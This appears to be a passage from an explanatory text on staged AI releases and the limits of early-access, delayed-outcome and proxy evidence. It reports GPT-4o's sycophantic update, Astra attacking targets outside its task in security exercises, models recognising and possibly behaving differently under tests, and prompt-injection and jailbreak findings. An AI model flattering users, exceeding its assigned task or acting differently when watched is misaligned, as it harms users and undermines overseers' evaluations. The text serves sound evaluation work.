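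Employees are often the first users, and they are also unusual. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by the new model, Astra, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety outside it, because outside users give the model different work.

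### Three restricted releases in 2026

OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026, the most capable of which was Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and that it told the government who was taking part. The business news site NDTV Profit reports that there were 20 partners and that the government had approved their names. The general public got the models on 9 July, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*.

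GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), said that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day, and that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it over the following days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was cautious because Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Only a small group of testers got access to its full cybersecurity abilities. They included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026).

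On 30 September, Google restricted access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, keeping it from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

These releases limited exposure, and some also gave defenders a head start. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got Astra first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Those are good reasons to choose early users by need and trustworthiness, but users chosen this way are a poor sample of the public. A developer that selects partners because they are unlikely to misuse a model will see little misuse.

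Such a stage can still provide useful evidence. OpenAI wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview whether safeguards constrain misuse and whether legitimate users can still do their normal work. Trusted partners are well placed to answer the second question because they have real tasks and can explain what a safeguard blocked. They can also report faults that appear only in their own software. If a model fails at an ordinary task for most of them, the developer learns something important without a random sample.

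Twenty partners provide little information about rates, however many requests they send. If outcomes within an organisation have a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.05, or 400. Even that figure is valid only if the partners are a random sample of all organisations.

### Different safeguards and absent attackers

Early users may also test a different system from the one the public gets. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the approved organisations could also use versions of the models with relaxed safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes a broadly available version of Astra without the most advanced cybersecurity features. Under Lonkar's rule, any change that affects behaviour creates a new candidate, so results from one configuration do not carry over to another. A partner who works without a safeguard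 cannot discover that it is easy to evade or that it blocks harmless requests.

Developers can also change safeguards because of what they learn in the early stage. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work during the GPT-5.6 preview and planned to use feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks before wider release. Suppose the safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests in a preview, and the team then loosens them until they stop 98%. Twice as many dangerous requests would get through, but the preview data would come from the stricter setting.

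Some misuse begins only after wide release, when attackers gain access. Suppose one in 10,000 public requests is an attempt at serious misuse, and the safeguards fail against 5% of attempts. At 10,000 requests a day, an attack succeeds about every 20 days. A preview with 10,000 requests from trusted partners may contain no attempts, in which case it would show no successful attacks even if the safeguards failed every time.

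Wide release also exposes an AI system to people who attack it repeatedly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried to redirect Astra with instructions hidden in material such as web pages. The company estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Others can reuse a successful method once someone publishes it.

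Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests how quickly this can matter. The company suspended its most capable models after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic believes the order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards in its Fable 5 model. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of its more restricted Mythos model, with cybersecurity tasks blocked.

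Developers can partly replace the missing attackers with red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to break the safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for jailbreaks that would work across many requests to GPT-5.6. Outside experts also attacked the model and continued through the preview. These tests provide much better evidence about attacks than the partners' ordinary use, but they don't show how often the public will attempt them or whether somebody will find a method the testers missed.

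### Random invitations and reweighting

A developer that must restrict access can still choose early users at random from those eligible. For example, it could draw 20 organisations by lot from 400 that meet its security conditions and use the other 380 as a concurrent control. The comparison would then be fair for the 400, but the result would be imprecise because only 20 organisations had access.

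Some organisations will decline the invitation, and those that accept may differ from the rest. The developer should therefore compare all the organisations it invited with all those it didn't. If half of the invited organisations accept and the invited group's failure rate is 0.5 percentage points higher, the candidate raises the failure rate by about one percentage point among those that accepted. This assumes that an invitation has no effect unless the organisation uses the candidate. The estimate doesn't cover the organisations that declined or anyone outside the list of 400, where most attackers are likely to be.

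Hait's weighting of test results by their share of real use can also correct for known differences between early and later users. In the example with two kinds of request, each outcome from a request for advice counts as 7, and each outcome from a programming question as one third. The candidate's weighted failure rate then matches its rate after full release, but it is less precise. The weights average 1, and the average of their squares is

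0.9 × (1/3)² + 0.1 × 7² = 5.

The approximate effective sample size is the number of requests divided by this average, so 10,000 early requests count as about 2,000. The estimate is also right only if people who ask for advice in early access are like those who will ask for it later. If the early group contains no attackers, reweighting cannot account for them, because there are no attacker outcomes to weight.

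### Reports that arrive after the decision

Some harms take time to surface. A user who gets bad tax advice, for instance, may not find out until the tax office writes to them. Suppose such harms surface ten days after the request, and that the candidate causes such a harm in 1% of requests and the baseline in 0.1%. The team runs three-day stages at 5%, 20% and 50%, then releases the candidate to everyone.

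| End of day | Decision | Candidate requests so far | Harms caused | Harms recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expand to 20% | 1,500 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | Expand to 50% | 7,500 | 75 | 0 |
| 9 | Release to everyone | 22,500 | 225 | 0 |
| 11 | Withdraw | 42,500 | 425 | 5 |

The candidate has no reported harms at any of the three expansions. The first 5 reports arrive on day 11, from the 500 requests that the candidate handled on day 1. The baseline handled 9,500 requests that day and produces about 10 reports, so the difference in rates is clear and the team withdraws the candidate. By then, another 420 harms have happened and will be reported over the next ten days.

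The simplest remedy is to wait. If the team stops using the candidate after day 3 and waits until the end of day 13, it will have all 15 reports from the first stage, and the candidate will cause no further harms during the wait. If the team keeps the candidate at 5% while it waits, the total will be about 65 harms. But waiting ten days after each of the three stages would lengthen a nine-day rollout to 39 days and would still miss a harm that takes three months to surface. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, so if a harm took ten days to surface, only use in the first three days or so could have led to reports before the public release.

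A strict conservative rule would count every candidate request as a possible failure until ten days had passed. With a safety budget of 100, no more than 100 requests could be waiting for an outcome at once, so the candidate could handle only about 10 a day.

In practice, delays vary, and the team gets some reports early. It can then count each request in proportion to the chance that a harm would have surfaced by now. Suppose the baseline's history shows that no harms surface on the day of the request, 5% surface by the end of the next day and 10% by the end of the day after that. At the end of day 3, the candidate's 1,500 requests are equivalent to

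500 × 0.10 + 500 × 0.05 + 500 × 0 = 75

requests with known outcomes. If there are no reports, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 4% on the rate of harm, instead of the 0.2% that 1,500 complete outcomes would give.

This correction assumes that the candidate's harms are reported as quickly as the baseline's. If the candidate's wrong answers are more convincing, people will discover them later and the bound will be too low. Comparing the candidate with the baseline's old record further favors the candidate, because the old counts are complete and the new ones are not. Using baseline trials run at the same time avoids that error if reporting delays are similar for both systems.

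### Watching proxies while outcomes are missing

While a team waits for the ground truth, meaning the actual outcomes, it can monitor proxies, measures that it can observe immediately and that tend to change when performance does. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studies proxies for systems that make risk decisions, such as fraud detectors. Payment companies commonly observe a fraud model for 120 days or more before they judge it.

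Solozobov used about 590,000 transactions from the IEEE-CIS fraud data set, introduced artificial changes and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected all the changes in the mix of transactions, including those that came with a change in which transactions were fraudulent. The proxies detected nothing when the mix stayed the same and the only change was in which transactions were fraudulent. No method that uses only the inputs, here the transactions, could detect such a change.

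The paper also scores how sufficient the available evidence is for a decision, based on its completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness. The score fell steadily while outcomes were missing. At day 60, it was 0.418 if nothing else had changed and 0.242 if the link between transactions and fraud had changed. By this measure, old evidence loses value even under stable conditions. Solozobov did not test which scores should lead to which actions, so a team can't tell from these figures when to stop a rollout.

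For the assistant, a change in tax law would be the undetectable case, because users keep asking the same questions but some answers that used to be right are now wrong. A candidate can also be worse from the start while its requests and answer lengths look normal. Comparing its answers with the baseline's on the same requests is a better check here, because it shows where the systems disagree. Solozobov lists this method among seven kinds of proxy, three of which the experiments tested. But somebody still has to find out which system is right, and the method misses mistakes that both systems make.

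### The GPT-4o update

A harm can also go permanently unrecorded because nobody measures it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

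OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the sycophantic model update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

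OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollout had taken only about a day, which is too short for a staged release to reveal much about slow effects on people. A longer A/B test with the same measures might not have helped, because users' approval was part of the problem.

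The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Using similar ratings in training and in the A/B test probably made the test less informative. If training raises ratings by making answers more flattering, the flattery will appear as an improvement in a test based on ratings.

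In the running example, suppose the candidate gives flattering but harmful answers to 2% of requests, and users rate these as successes. It also fails visibly on 0.8%. Its true failure rate is 2.8%, but the recorded rate is 0.8%, which is better than the baseline's 1%. Conservative UCB would gradually give this candidate more requests, and the safety budget would show a gain. An e-process comparing the two systems would eventually give strong evidence for the candidate, and more trials would strengthen these wrong conclusions.

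Partial reporting can have the same effect. If users report 10% of the baseline's harms but only 5% of the candidate's, a candidate that causes twice as many harms will produce the same number of reports. A sycophantic model could easily reduce reporting this way, since people are less likely to complain about advice they enjoyed. Harms to people outside the conversation are even harder to count. The victim of a fraudulent message will probably not know that an AI system wrote it, and cannot rate the answer.

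### Auditing a random sample

A team can look for unrecorded harm by drawing random conversations from both systems, including ones that nobody complained about. Trained reviewers should then score them without knowing which system wrote each answer. In the example, reviewers who recognised the flattering answers as failures would find about 28 failures in 1,000 of the candidate's conversations and 10 in 1,000 of the baseline's. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this difference about 90% of the time.

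Even a small audit would probably have caught a defect as noticeable as GPT-4o's sycophancy if the reviewers had been asked to look for it. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts, but their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. An audit can therefore miss a harm that its scoring guide leaves out. It can also miss what happens after a conversation ends, such as a user following bad advice. Severe failures that occur once in 10,000 requests are too rare for an audit of this size, and privacy rules may prevent reviewers from reading some conversations.

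After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches when proxy measures or expert testers indicate behavioural problems, even if A/B tests look good. This is reasonable, although nobody knows how often testers' misgivings will hold back a good model. OpenAI also planned an optional testing phase for some releases, in which users could give direct feedback. These volunteers would not be a random sample, but their written comments could describe a problem that ratings miss.

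### Models that recognise tests

Test results can also mislead if a model recognises it is being tested and behaves differently. In OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This suggests that test recognition did not explain Astra's better result, though a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

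Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates in its tests of Astra, where the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

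A model that recognizes a test can look worse as well as better. In simulated security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task, and its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the exercises overstate the danger. The institute could not yet tell how much considering this possibility affected Astra's actions.

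According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests during training and set thresholds for blocking. More realistic tests are also harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. A canary uses real requests, so the model has even less to recognise. But no finite test can rule out behaviour that changes after approval.

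### Monitoring after release

Developers therefore keep looking for problems after release. Williams and colleagues apply the same graders to live conversations as to replayed ones, which shows whether their forecasts were right. OpenAI looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools. It also has a process for reproducing newly discovered jailbreaks, fixing them and adding them to its evaluations.

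Monitoring after release covers the attackers and ordinary users who were absent from earlier stages. But it depends on the same kinds of measure, so a harm that the graders don't recognise will still go unrecorded. Monitoring also detects many harms only after they have happened. If an attacker has used a model to find a security flaw, withdrawing the model will not take that knowledge away.
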